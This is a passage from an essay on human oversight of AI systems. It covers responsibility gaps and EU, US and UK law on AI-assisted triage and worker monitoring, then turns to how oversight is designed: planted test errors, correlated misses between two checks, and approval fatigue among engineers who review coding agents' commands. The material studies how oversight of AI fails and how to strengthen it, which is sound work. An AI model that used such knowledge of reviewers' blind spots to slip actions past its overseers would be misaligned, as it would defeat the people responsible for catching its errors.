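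In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) offer a better way to choose between them. They argue that people who set an AI agent's rules before it starts work owe an explanation for the results, even if they were not at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. They call this strict moral answerability. The reasoning extends to the managers in this case, who could have tested the target before imposing it, whereas the moderator had 20 seconds.

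Managers who had tested the target thoroughly might have a good explanation, and the viewer could hear it without first proving that anyone was at fault. Baum and colleagues discuss an objection based on moral luck, which is that a careful manager may have to answer for a rare accident while a careless one never does, because nobody happened to get hurt. That is a reason to examine targets before an accident, but it doesn't excuse a manager who has had one.

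A company might hope to settle the matter by having someone declare that they take responsibility. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether such a declaration could close a responsibility gap. A senior manager who publicly accepted responsibility for the target would at least give the viewer someone to question. The moderator's click on "approve" should not count as such a declaration, since someone who would lose their job for refusing to click has not freely accepted responsibility.

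Part of the disagreement is about responsibility itself. Oimann and Tollon (2024) argue that researchers often talk past each other because they don't state their assumptions, especially about whether being responsible or the practice of holding people responsible comes first. Someone who thinks being responsible comes first will want to establish what the managers knew and controlled, while someone who starts from the practice may find it enough that holding the managers responsible is fair and leads to safer targets. Both could accept every fact in the moderator's case and still disagree about whether there is a responsibility gap.

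Danaher, by contrast, thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome. He has in mind tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and any decision sacrifices something important, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients. People who make such choices for others carry a heavy burden, and Danaher mentions content moderators as an example. A machine could decide without suffering, but this spares people only if they don't then look for a human to blame. Danaher therefore thinks they should sometimes accept the gap, provided the system is reliable and the choice really is tragic.

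The philosopher Di Nucci objects that delegating a decision doesn't reduce anyone's responsibility for it, so hospital managers who let a machine allocate their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had allocated it themselves. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate can be blameless even when the choice itself could not be, and that it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible for a tragic choice. He concedes that companies could abuse this by calling an ordinary decision tragic. To prevent that, he wants open discussion before anyone delegates. He also suggests insurance funds to compensate people for unexpected harm.

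The moderator would have removed the video after watching to the end because it encouraged self-harm, so the case was not a dilemma. Footage of a massacre is closer to one, because it may be evidence of a crime but may also traumatise viewers and humiliate the victims' families. If a reliable AI system weighed these considerations and its decision still hurt someone, it could be wrong to blame whoever was on shift. The company would still have to explain why that person had only 20 seconds to check.

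## What the law asks of each layer

A company that rushes its overseers may owe someone an explanation even if the law doesn't require it to give one. Its legal duty depends on the country, the overseer's contract and what the AI system decides.

Suppose a private hospital uses an AI system to rank arriving patients by urgency, and a triage nurse checks each ranking. Monitoring software times the nurse's decisions and has reported the nurse to a manager twice this week for being slow. The AI ranks a patient with chest pain as able to wait, the nurse confirms this after 20 seconds, and the patient has a heart attack in the waiting room. If the patient seeks compensation and the nurse contests the reports, their claims will usually fall under different laws.

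### Two high-risk systems in one hospital

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III to the Act lists many of these, including systems that triage emergency patients and, under a separate heading, systems that monitor and evaluate workers. The hospital therefore has two high-risk systems and separate duties for each.

Those duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same date on its page *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their developers significantly change the design, so the hospital's existing software could stay outside the rules for years.

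According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers, which the Act calls providers, must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Developers can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

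The Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of deployers, in this case the hospital. The hospital must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell workers before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace. It must also suspend a system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may be dangerous.

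A 20-second check may or may not break these rules. "Support" could well include enough time, but Article 26 does not mention time or workload, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. If the developer's instructions called for at least a minute per patient, a faster target would breach the hospital's duty to follow them. Developers could limit speed targets in this way, but one that sells its product as a way to save nurses' time has little reason to.

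Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 makes the developer responsible for enabling overseers to be aware of automation bias, even though the deployer controls several of its causes, including workload. They argue that this duty is more than a notification requirement because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, though developers might treat it as one that a warning on the nurse's login screen could satisfy. They also think it plausible that deployers share the duty to the extent that they control the causes.

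Proving a breach would be difficult because a single decision rarely shows automation bias, and experts may disagree about what the correct decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine the conditions of oversight, including the time stamps on decisions. The hospital's monitoring software would have recorded those time stamps. Thousands of approvals made in under 20 seconds each could be strong evidence against the hospital that set the target, provided the hospital still had the records.

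### When monitoring a worker counts as high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain which workplace systems the Act covers. They are not binding, but they interpret the category broadly. Software that systematically measures the speed or quality of workers' work is covered even if the score does not affect pay. The rules also protect self-employed people, so a freelance rater could benefit.

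One of the Commission's examples resembles the London moderators' rule of three low scores. An online platform suspends tutors for a month if their score stays below 4 out of 5 for three consecutive weeks, and later closes their accounts if low ratings persist. The Commission classifies this as high-risk because it can end someone's work. Some systems in Annex III can be exempt from the high-risk rules if they do only minor or preparatory tasks, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) says this exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. Software that scores individual overseers will usually profile them.

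The guidelines exempt systems that serve only safety purposes. They also exempt systems that support workers without pressing them to produce more, provided the systems warn only the worker. A camera that chimes when a test driver looks away would probably be exempt, but not if the employer also used its data to rate the driver. Employers therefore have some reason to warn an overseer without also telling a manager.

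The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so the Act may not apply at all to a plain timer that divides a shift by the number of decisions and reports anyone below a fixed target. Such a timer could put as much pressure on the nurse as an AI system would.

The lower layer may also be unregulated. Annex III does not list ordinary content moderation, so a high-risk system could monitor a moderator in the EU who checks an AI that is not high-risk. For the nurse, both layers are probably covered, so the manager who receives the nurse's scores needs authority to disregard them, just as the nurse needs authority to disregard a ranking.

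### Decisions about the patient and the nurse

The hospital could argue that Article 22 of the GDPR, on which the Uber drivers relied, does not cover the triage decision because a nurse makes it. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. If a speed target leads nurses to accept almost every ranking within seconds, the patient could argue that the AI's ranking is itself an automated decision, and the hospital could lose its defence.

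Article 22 of the GDPR would help the nurse if the software had dismissed the nurse by itself, but it only reported the nurse to a manager. Article 86 of the AI Act may be more useful once the high-risk rules apply. It gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them, even if a person made the decision. That would address Metikoš's worry that a company can avoid explaining its software by adding a human reviewer.

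The EU's Platform Work Directive gives stronger rights to people who work through digital platforms. It could cover the nurse if an app organised the shift, and probably a rater paid by the task, since it includes online work. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge them, and only a human can decide to suspend or dismiss them (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026). Workers can also ask for a human review and contest decisions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Simet and Bacciarelli show why this matters by citing a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing.

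The directive also protects some overseers. Platforms must assign people to oversee their automated management systems, give them the authority to override decisions, and not dismiss or discipline them for doing that job. This protection covers people like Uber's risk team in Krakow, who check the software that manages other workers, but not a rater who judges a laboratory's language model. The AI Act has no equivalent protection for someone who overrides a high-risk system.

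Workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has written it into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so for the Platform Work Directive by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), an article on the Hungarian news site 444. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. The Czech Republic expected its main provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027 (Szabová, 2026, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*).

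Germany had not published a draft by the start of December, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026) reports that the government had already said it did not plan to extend the rules beyond platform work. A nurse or moderator in an ordinary job there would therefore gain nothing from the directive.

### Who compensates the patient

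The AI Act allows regulators to fine companies but does not compensate people who are harmed. The EU's new Product Liability Directive may help the patient. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by a defect even if the manufacturer was not careless.

The patient would normally have to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them. Htin points out in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that courts must presume the link if the AI's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The patient still has to show that the link is likely, and the developer can try to rebut the presumption.

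If the triage software was defective, the nurse's mistake would not reduce what the developer owes the patient, because the directive keeps a manufacturer fully liable even when someone else's act or omission contributed to the harm. This is good protection against a moral crumple zone, at least for the patient's claim. The developer might later try to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law.

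The hospital is not normally a manufacturer, so a claim over its speed target would depend on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier to prove when they involve AI, but withdrew it in 2025. The patient could also argue that the monitoring software was defective. That would be a novel claim, since the software timed the nurse as its makers intended and the hospital decided how to use the times.

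The Product Liability Directive also covers only certain kinds of harm, mainly injury, damaged property and lost data. If an AI wrongfully refused a customer a loan and a hurried reviewer at the bank confirmed the decision, the customer would have no claim under the directive for the lost money.

### Employees and contractors in the United States

An American patient would probably sue the hospital, which is better able to pay than the nurse. Under a doctrine called *respondeat superior*, employers are liable for harm that their employees negligently cause in the course of their work, so the hospital cannot escape liability by showing that the nurse made the mistake. The nurse may be personally liable too, and having to meet a speed target is not usually a defence.

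The hospital may also have been negligent in setting the target. Htin discusses a formula that the American judge Learned Hand used to decide whether someone has been careless:

B < P × L

Failing to take a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

Htin argues that the formula fails when a clinician has to check an AI system that detects patterns people can't see, because no amount of effort would be enough. The formula is easier to apply to a speed target. Suppose the hospital has 50,000 triage patients a year and gives nurses one more minute for each. The extra time would total about 833 hours and cost $50,000 at $60 an hour. If it prevented one $1 million injury every ten years, it would save an average of $100,000 a year, so by this test the hospital would be negligent not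 to allow it. The hospital can calculate the cost, but it can't know the saving without measuring how many more errors nurses catch when they have longer.

The patient has a weaker claim if the nurse is an independent contractor, because a company is generally not liable for a contractor's negligence. A court may still find it liable if the company controlled the work closely enough to be the real employer, or if the patient reasonably believed the nurse worked for the hospital. Software that times every decision is useful evidence of control, so a company that monitors contractors this closely may find it harder to deny responsibility for their mistakes.

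Contractors often lack the wage and dismissal protections that employees have, and their contracts may require them to reimburse the company for losses. This may affect more overseers in future. In the opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably, you*, McClune (2026) observes that some companies have laid off senior staff and then hired them back as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them.

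A viewer hurt by a video that a moderator wrongly approved would face a different obstacle, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act has generally protected platforms from liability for what their users post. The moderator could lose their job over the decision while the platform owed the viewer nothing, even if the platform's target had left the moderator too little time to watch the video.

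### Quota laws and bills on automated management

Several American states restrict speed quotas in warehouses. California's law, in effect since 2022, requires large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of each quota. Employers may not punish workers for missing a quota that was undisclosed or that prevented them from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety law. Workers can ask for their own speed data from the previous 90 days.

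New York has a similar law, which also lets workers request combined speed data for colleagues doing similar work at the same site. A worker can then see whether a target is unusual or hard for everyone. Minnesota, Washington and Oregon also have quota laws.

In 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon argued that it had no fixed quotas because it compared workers with their peers. The Commissioner said this was exactly the kind of system the law was meant to prevent. Amazon appealed, but the case shows that a legislature can regulate a target that changes with coworkers' performance.

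These laws protect warehouse workers, not the nurse or the reviewers in India and Costa Rica who checked Amazon's camera footage. They show only how a state can regulate the upper layer. An equivalent rule for people who oversee AI would forbid employers from punishing them for missing a quota that left no time for the required check. The nurse could then refuse to rush without having to prove the ranking wrong.

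In 2025 California's legislature passed a bill to regulate automated management more widely. SB 7, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relied mainly on such a system, a human reviewer would have had to consider other relevant information as well. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October, objecting that its notice requirements were too broad. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, introduced a new version, SB 947, in 2026.

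Newsom also pointed to rules from California's privacy regulator, whose requirements for automated decisions are due to apply from 1 January 2027. They cover important decisions, including those about work, when technology replaces or largely replaces a human decision. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A manager who dismisses an overseer after only glancing at a score would probably not meet this standard.

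### Responsibility for driving in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility away from the person supervising one kind of AI, the self-driving vehicle. A company can apply for authorisation if its vehicle can drive safely and legally without anyone controlling or monitoring it. Once authorised, the company is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself, and can face fines or lose its authorisation. Withholding safety information from regulators, or giving them false information, is a crime. The government aims to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

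While the vehicle is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is not guilty of offences such as careless driving. They must take over when the vehicle signals them to, and the signal must give them enough time to do so. If they ignore it, they can become responsible again. An injured person can usually claim from the vehicle's insurer, which may then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

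The Act would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez, because Uber's test car needed an operator to watch the road. Copying the rule directly would not help the triage nurse either, as long as the hospital says the AI needs checking. But the hospital would have to choose between claiming that the AI was safe without a nurse and claiming that the nurse's check was necessary. The first claim would require it to prove the AI's safety to a regulator and answer for the system's ordinary errors. With the second, it could hardly defend a target that made the check useless.

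A rule like the one about taking over could help other overseers too. It would hold the nurse responsible only after a clear warning and enough time to respond, and the hospital or developer would be responsible for everything else. This would work badly when an AI confidently ranks a dangerous case as safe, because the AI would give no warning, and the nurse would avoid blame while the patient might be no safer. A fairer version would also hold the nurse responsible for ignoring an obvious danger when there was time to notice it.

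Employers could object that overseers with less to lose will be less careful. The Act addresses this for drivers by keeping some duties and removing others. Under the same approach, a hospital could still discipline a nurse who approved rankings without looking at patients, but could not hold the nurse responsible for errors that the hospital's own target had made impossible to catch.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is more relevant to the London moderators. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". People subject to significant decisions of this kind can contest them and ask for a human to intervene. This could help a moderator whom software placed on a performance plan, but it would not limit how many videos the moderator had to review in an hour.

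### Green's objection to oversight mandates

Some critics think laws requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and found that people are often unable to provide the oversight the policies require, and that the policies make flawed algorithms seem safe enough to use. Agencies can then adopt a bad system and "shirk accountability" for its harms, because a person was supposed to catch its mistakes.

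Green's argument about governments also applies to the private hospital. A rule that requires a nurse's check may reassure patients and regulators even if the nurse has no time to check anything. Monitoring can make this false reassurance more convincing, because the hospital can produce a record showing that a nurse reviewed every case.

One reply, from Laux and Ruschemeier's reading of the AI Act, is to enforce the requirement that oversight be effective. They want the Act's forthcoming technical standards to refer to current research on automation bias and how people work with AI. Htin also wants to strengthen the duty rather than abandon it. Under Htin's proposal, deployers would be negligent if they put a person in charge of a high-risk system without designing the work around what people can do. They would also have to train overseers for the system's failures as well as its normal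 use.

Both replies accept much of Green's evidence, but even imperfect overseers catch some errors, as the students in Skitka's flight simulations did. A promise of human review can also give people something to enforce, as in the surviving claims against UnitedHealth.

But these replies depend on someone checking whether the oversight works. Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using it, show evidence that the planned human oversight is effective, and submit both to democratic review. A hospital held to the same standard could not rely on the nurse's presence alone. Without such a requirement, Green's criticism is most convincing where the overseer works under a speed target, because the employer has made the check less reliable but still cites it as a safeguard.

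### The test that no rule clearly requires

None of these laws expressly requires a deployer to test how monitoring its workers affects their oversight of AI. Several come close.

| Rule | Who has the duty | Whom it mainly protects | Closest requirement to a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, for the triage system | Developer and hospital | Patients | The system must allow effective human oversight |
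| AI Act, for the monitoring system | Software supplier and hospital | Monitored workers | The hospital must act if it has reason to suspect a danger |
| Platform Work Directive | Platform | Platform workers | The platform must evaluate the effects of automated decisions on workers at least every two years |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer | Injured people | A court may examine the product after an injury |
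| American negligence law | Hospital, nurse and developer | Injured people | A jury may ask whether a reasonable hospital would have run a test |
| State warehouse quota laws | Large warehouse employers | Warehouse workers | A quota may not prevent breaks or compliance with safety law |
| Automated Vehicles Act | Authorised company | Road users and the person in the driver's seat | The vehicle must be safe without human monitoring |

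The gap arises because most of these rules treat the nurse either as a safeguard for the patient or as a worker who needs protection. A bad target puts pressure on the nurse as a worker, which makes the nurse a weaker safeguard. A hospital could assess the triage system for risks to patients and the monitoring system for risks to nurses, and find both acceptable, without comparing how many wrong rankings nurses catch with and without the target.

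Other parts of the AI Act do not clearly close the gap. Developers of high-risk systems must assess foreseeable risks, but the supplier of the monitoring software may not know that its customer's nurses are checking another AI. Public bodies and some private deployers must assess the effect of certain high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them. They must describe how people will oversee the system, but even an accurate description may not show how many errors those people miss.

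Regulators could interpret "effective" oversight to require a comparison, or a court might decide that a careful hospital would have made one. Until then, a hospital has a legal reason not to make the comparison. If it did and found that the target made nurses miss heart attacks, the finding could trigger its duty to suspend the monitoring system and report the danger, and the patient's lawyers could ask for the results. A hospital that never made the comparison could say it had no reason to suspect a problem.

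## Designing layered oversight so that someone answers for it

An employer can't plead ignorance of the errors its overseers miss if it routinely tests them on cases whose answers it already knows.

### Errors with known answers

The employer supplements the ordinary queue with AI decisions that experts have already found to be wrong, and counts how many each overseer catches. Unlike an agreement score, this count is zero for someone who approves everything. The queue also needs decisions known to be correct, because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

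Results from a browser game show that both dangerous and safe cases matter. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed more than 40,000 runs of the game, in which players approve or deny an AI coding agent's commands under time pressure. The average player missed a third of the dangerous commands, and 7 per cent approved everything. About 35 per cent caught every threat, but only 21 per cent did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. These rates don't predict how often an engineer would miss a real threat, because roughly a third of the game's commands were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work, and players knew they were taking a test.

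Small tests are too noisy to judge one person. A nurse who catches 80 per cent of errors could easily score anywhere from 65 to 95 per cent on 20 planted ones. But a hospital can test a policy, such as the speed target, by comparing a whole team's pooled results with and without it, though no law expressly requires this comparison. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80 to 70 per cent, the hospital would need about 300 planted errors with the target in force and 300 without it. Thirty nurses could provide that if each reviewed ten with the target and ten without.

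Planted cases take time away from real ones, and in triage an invented emergency could delay a real patient. A hospital would do better to use recorded cases in separate paid sessions. But nurses would then know they were being tested and might take more care than usual, so the results would probably make the hospital look better than it is.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as an error. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students, and gave feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. One tutor described seeing a problem in one chat, but "then in another chat I see it as the opposite". The tutors noticed that they contradicted each other and asked for a common standard.

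Faas and colleagues conclude that without a fixed standard, nobody can measure how well overseers detect errors. Software can display the standard and show tutors where they disagree, but the teaching team, the deployer or the developer has to choose it and answer for that choice. Otherwise the decision falls to whichever overseer is reviewing the conversation.

### Reviewing approvals, and keeping coaching separate

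When a quality team checks overrides more closely than approvals, an overseer needs to be more certain that the AI is wrong before an override is worth the risk. Suppose overseers make 1,000 decisions, including 50 overrides, and the team has time to review 100. If it reviews every override, it can review only 50 of the 950 approvals, so a wrong approval has about a 5 per cent chance of being reviewed. Sampling both groups at 10 per cent would give every decision the same chance of review.

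Reviewers would then spend most of their time confirming good decisions. If 10 of the 950 approvals are wrong, a sample of 95 will contain one of them on average. A hospital could find more by sampling low-urgency rankings more heavily, because a mistake there leaves a sick patient waiting. Reviewers should judge each case before they see the AI's or the nurse's answer. Otherwise, they may repeat the AI's mistake.

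An overseer who learns privately which errors they missed can improve without having to defend each one to a manager. The tutors received comments on their feedback through an inbox in the software, and they valued the comments and wanted them more often. Their pay and jobs didn't depend on the comments, so the study doesn't show how people would respond if they did. The main reason to separate coaching data from disciplinary data is that people have less incentive to protect a score that can't be used against them.

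Separating coaching from discipline may leave a dangerous overseer in the job. A company shouldn't rely on private coaching for a test driver who spends a third of a trip looking down. It could specify in advance which behavior goes to an investigator instead, such as repeatedly approving cases too fast to have read them. The investigator would have to hear the overseer's account before recommending a sanction.

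### Time to check, and power to stop

A workload cap should be based on how long a careful check takes. If nurses working without a target need two minutes per patient, and have 50 minutes of each hour free for checking, one nurse can check 25 rankings an hour. An AI that ranks 100 patients an hour then needs four nurses. A hospital that can't afford four has to decide which rankings will go unchecked, and it shouldn't record those as reviewed.

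Even with a cap, engineers at the AI company Anthropic could not read everything their AI agents produce. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program.) *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own workforce, estimates that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read all their agents' output. For engineering and research, *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, by the software engineer Hochstein (2026), relays an estimate that one week's output would take 424 hours to read at 250 words a minute, when a week has only 168 hours. Most of the output will therefore go unread, and a manager should decide which parts to skip rather than leave each engineer to guess.

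Overseers also need the power to stop a system, not just to reject its individual decisions. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who supervise software agents. One had found that redirecting a straying agent didn't work, so they had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. But another team had set up the agent and probably chosen the model, so this developer could stop the agent but apparently couldn't replace its model.

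A nurse who sees the same wrong ranking five times in a shift should be able to suspend the triage system without asking permission. Pausing it in good faith shouldn't lower the nurse's score. Restarting it should require a written decision from a manager, who then answers for what the system does next. Needless pauses are expensive, and in triage they are also risky, because nurses have to rank every patient unaided until the system returns. The hospital has to staff and practise for these pauses.

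### When two checks miss the same errors

Organisations often add a second check when they don't fully trust the first. How much this helps depends on whether the two checks miss the same errors. If each misses 10 per cent and their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If they always miss the same errors, both miss 10 per cent and the second check adds nothing. For two checks with the same miss rate m, the general formula is:

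P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checks' misses. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both checks miss exactly the same errors.

| Correlation (ρ) | Errors that both checks miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.25 | about 33 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 | 100 |

Two models from the same family may make many of the same mistakes, because the same developer has trained them in similar ways, usually on much of the same data. If that data contained few patients whose heart attacks caused nausea instead of chest pain, both models may rank such a patient as able to wait.

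In a three-layer arrangement, correlated errors could lead the monitoring system to penalise a good overseer. For example, one model might rank patients as urgent or not, while another from the same family grades the nurse who checks the rankings. Suppose each model misjudges 10 per cent of patients, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. Of every 1,000 patients, the triage model gets 100 wrong, and the grading model makes the same mistake on 64 of them. A nurse who corrected all 100 rankings would have 64 corrections marked as errors. If the grading model's errors were independent, the number would be 10. The grading model is 90 per cent accurate in both cases, so its supplier's overall accuracy figure wouldn't reveal the problem.

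Buying the monitoring system from a different developer should help, but it doesn't guarantee independence, because developers draw on much of the same public text. It also requires a second contract and may mean accepting a weaker model, though this can still be worthwhile. If the first check misses 10 per cent of errors, an independent second check that misses 20 per cent leaves 2 per cent uncaught. A second check that misses only 10 per cent, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the first, leaves 5.5 per cent.

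An employer can plant errors to measure how often two checks miss the same ones. If each check misses 20 of 200 planted errors and the misses are independent, about two errors should get past both. If 12 do, the second check catches only 8 of the 20 errors that get past the first.

People's judgments can also become correlated with an AI system's. Some of the tutors valued their task because they learned from the assistant's conversations, and Faas and colleagues warn that this may weaken the independent judgment that makes oversight useful. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their answers were similar. That confidence is reasonable only to the extent that the agents tend to make different mistakes.

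### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many similar requests may start approving them without reading. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, traces the term "approval fatigue" to a paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi. Neely also mentions Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that better automation leaves operators with less practice for the moments when they are needed.

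Anthropic published figures on human and automated review when it made automatic approval the default in Claude Code, its coding agent. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), an article by the software vendor Unless, reports that users approved 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. Human review caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89 per cent. Anthropic's announcement accompanied a trial with 1,053 paid testers.

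The 97 per cent approval rate proves little by itself, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98 per cent of requests if 98 per cent were safe. The 13.6 per cent figure is much more worrying. Players in Wauters's game caught about two-thirds of the threats, which fits the idea that people miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare, although the two tasks differ in other ways. Unless argues that Anthropic had no commercial reason to make human review look bad, but the company had just replaced permission requests with an automated check, so it had some reason to show that the requests did little. Even so, the bias would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

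If the two checks missed errors independently, adding the human review to the automated check would lower the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11 per cent to about 9.5 per cent. That is a small gain for many interruptions to Claude Code users, who Anthropic reports spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

Neely's remedies are fewer requests, a short list of actions that always need a person, and a second check by a different system. Reducing the number of requests leaves more time for each one. An engineer who can spare 30 minutes a day for 200 requests has nine seconds for each. If software lets the 180 least risky ones through, the engineer has a minute and a half for each of the other 20. But then only the automated check can catch a harmful command among the 180.

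*Unless* recommends setting the agent's limits in advance and having the system enforce them. An agent without access to the live customer database can't delete it, even if a tired engineer approves the deletion. Such limits also block some useful work, but they help with accountability because the person who sets them has time to think and can explain the choice later, while someone approving the day's two-hundredth request probably can't.

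Faas and colleagues write that an approval someone gives as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all". A company should therefore not cite such approvals as evidence of human review. Neely points out that approval steps can still be useful early on, because people learn what a new system does by reading every output.

### How engineers supervise agents

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers supervised agents by setting limits and standing instructions beforehand, planning the task with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched, partly because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Agents now take on much longer tasks, which may make watching both more important and harder.

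Many of these developers took shortcuts in their reviews because there was so much code. Some judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming it had followed the plan. Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. That can be efficient if the tests are good, but an agent that writes both the code and the tests may build the same misunderstanding into both. Practice varied a lot. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know how the code worked. Another shipped a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading lines that "looked legit".

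Anthropic's staff now do this kind of work on a large scale. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, according to Wilmers and colleagues. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that "meta-work", the management of agents, rose from 10 to 22 per cent of employees' interactive sessions. The share was highest in infrastructure, at 29 per cent. These figures don't measure how much of their working time employees spend on meta-work. Hochstein's examples of meta-work include performance reviews of agents and an agent that sorts other agents' requests.

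In the study, agents spent 80 per cent of the elapsed time in their sessions waiting for human input. Neely cautions that this figure includes time when employees have gone home for the night. A manager who treated idle agents as a performance problem would push engineers to answer faster, much as Amazon's timers push its camera reviewers. Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

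Engineers also had trouble telling which requests were urgent. One compared the agents to children who use the same tone to ask for help with a juice box and with a bleeding finger. Software that ranked requests by possible harm would let engineers focus on the most serious ones. Someone would have to check the ranking, though, because a dangerous request ranked last might wait all day.

These engineers supervise AI, but it is less clear whether software also monitors them in a way that has consequences. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report, lists the data used in the workforce study, including records of AI use, measures of employees' output, internal messages and calendars. A company with such data could score individual engineers, but the published accounts of the study don't say that Anthropic does. They also describe pressure to leave a record. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the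 study as calling work in unlogged meetings and direct messages "invisible, confusing, and discouraged".

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* (Cawley, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched, though this doesn't establish that software scores anyone.

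### Overseers with more power

Well-paid engineers have limited attention and face pressure to hurry, just as moderators do. One Anthropic employee described an "eternal pressure at Anthropic to move as fast as possible". Engineers' code commits, the changes they save to a shared program, rose fivefold in six months. If an employer rewarded commits without measuring review quality, engineers would have the same reason to approve quickly that moderators have under a quota.

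The point about fear of dismissal applies less well to engineers. The London moderators could lose their jobs over three low scores and couldn't change the target. Engineers can often divide a task, restrict what an agent may do, or refuse to release its work. Anthropic reports that in a typical Claude Code session, people make most decisions about what to do and Claude makes most decisions about how to do it. Someone with that much control usually bears more responsibility for a failure than a moderator with 21 seconds. But job titles are a poor guide to how much control someone has, as in the case of the developer whose agent another team had set up.

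More freedom doesn't solve everything either. The tutors could choose how to do their reviews and found the workload manageable, but they called the task boring and doubted that their feedback changed anything. For most of the term it didn't, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before using it to change the assistant. Faas and colleagues then added a filter for choosing conversations and a way to share interesting ones with other tutors, which the tutors liked, and used the feedback to revise the assistant once. Afterwards the tutors saw more purpose in the task but still couldn't tell whether particular comments had any effect. Regular reports on what the developer had changed might have fixed that, though better pay probably wouldn't have.

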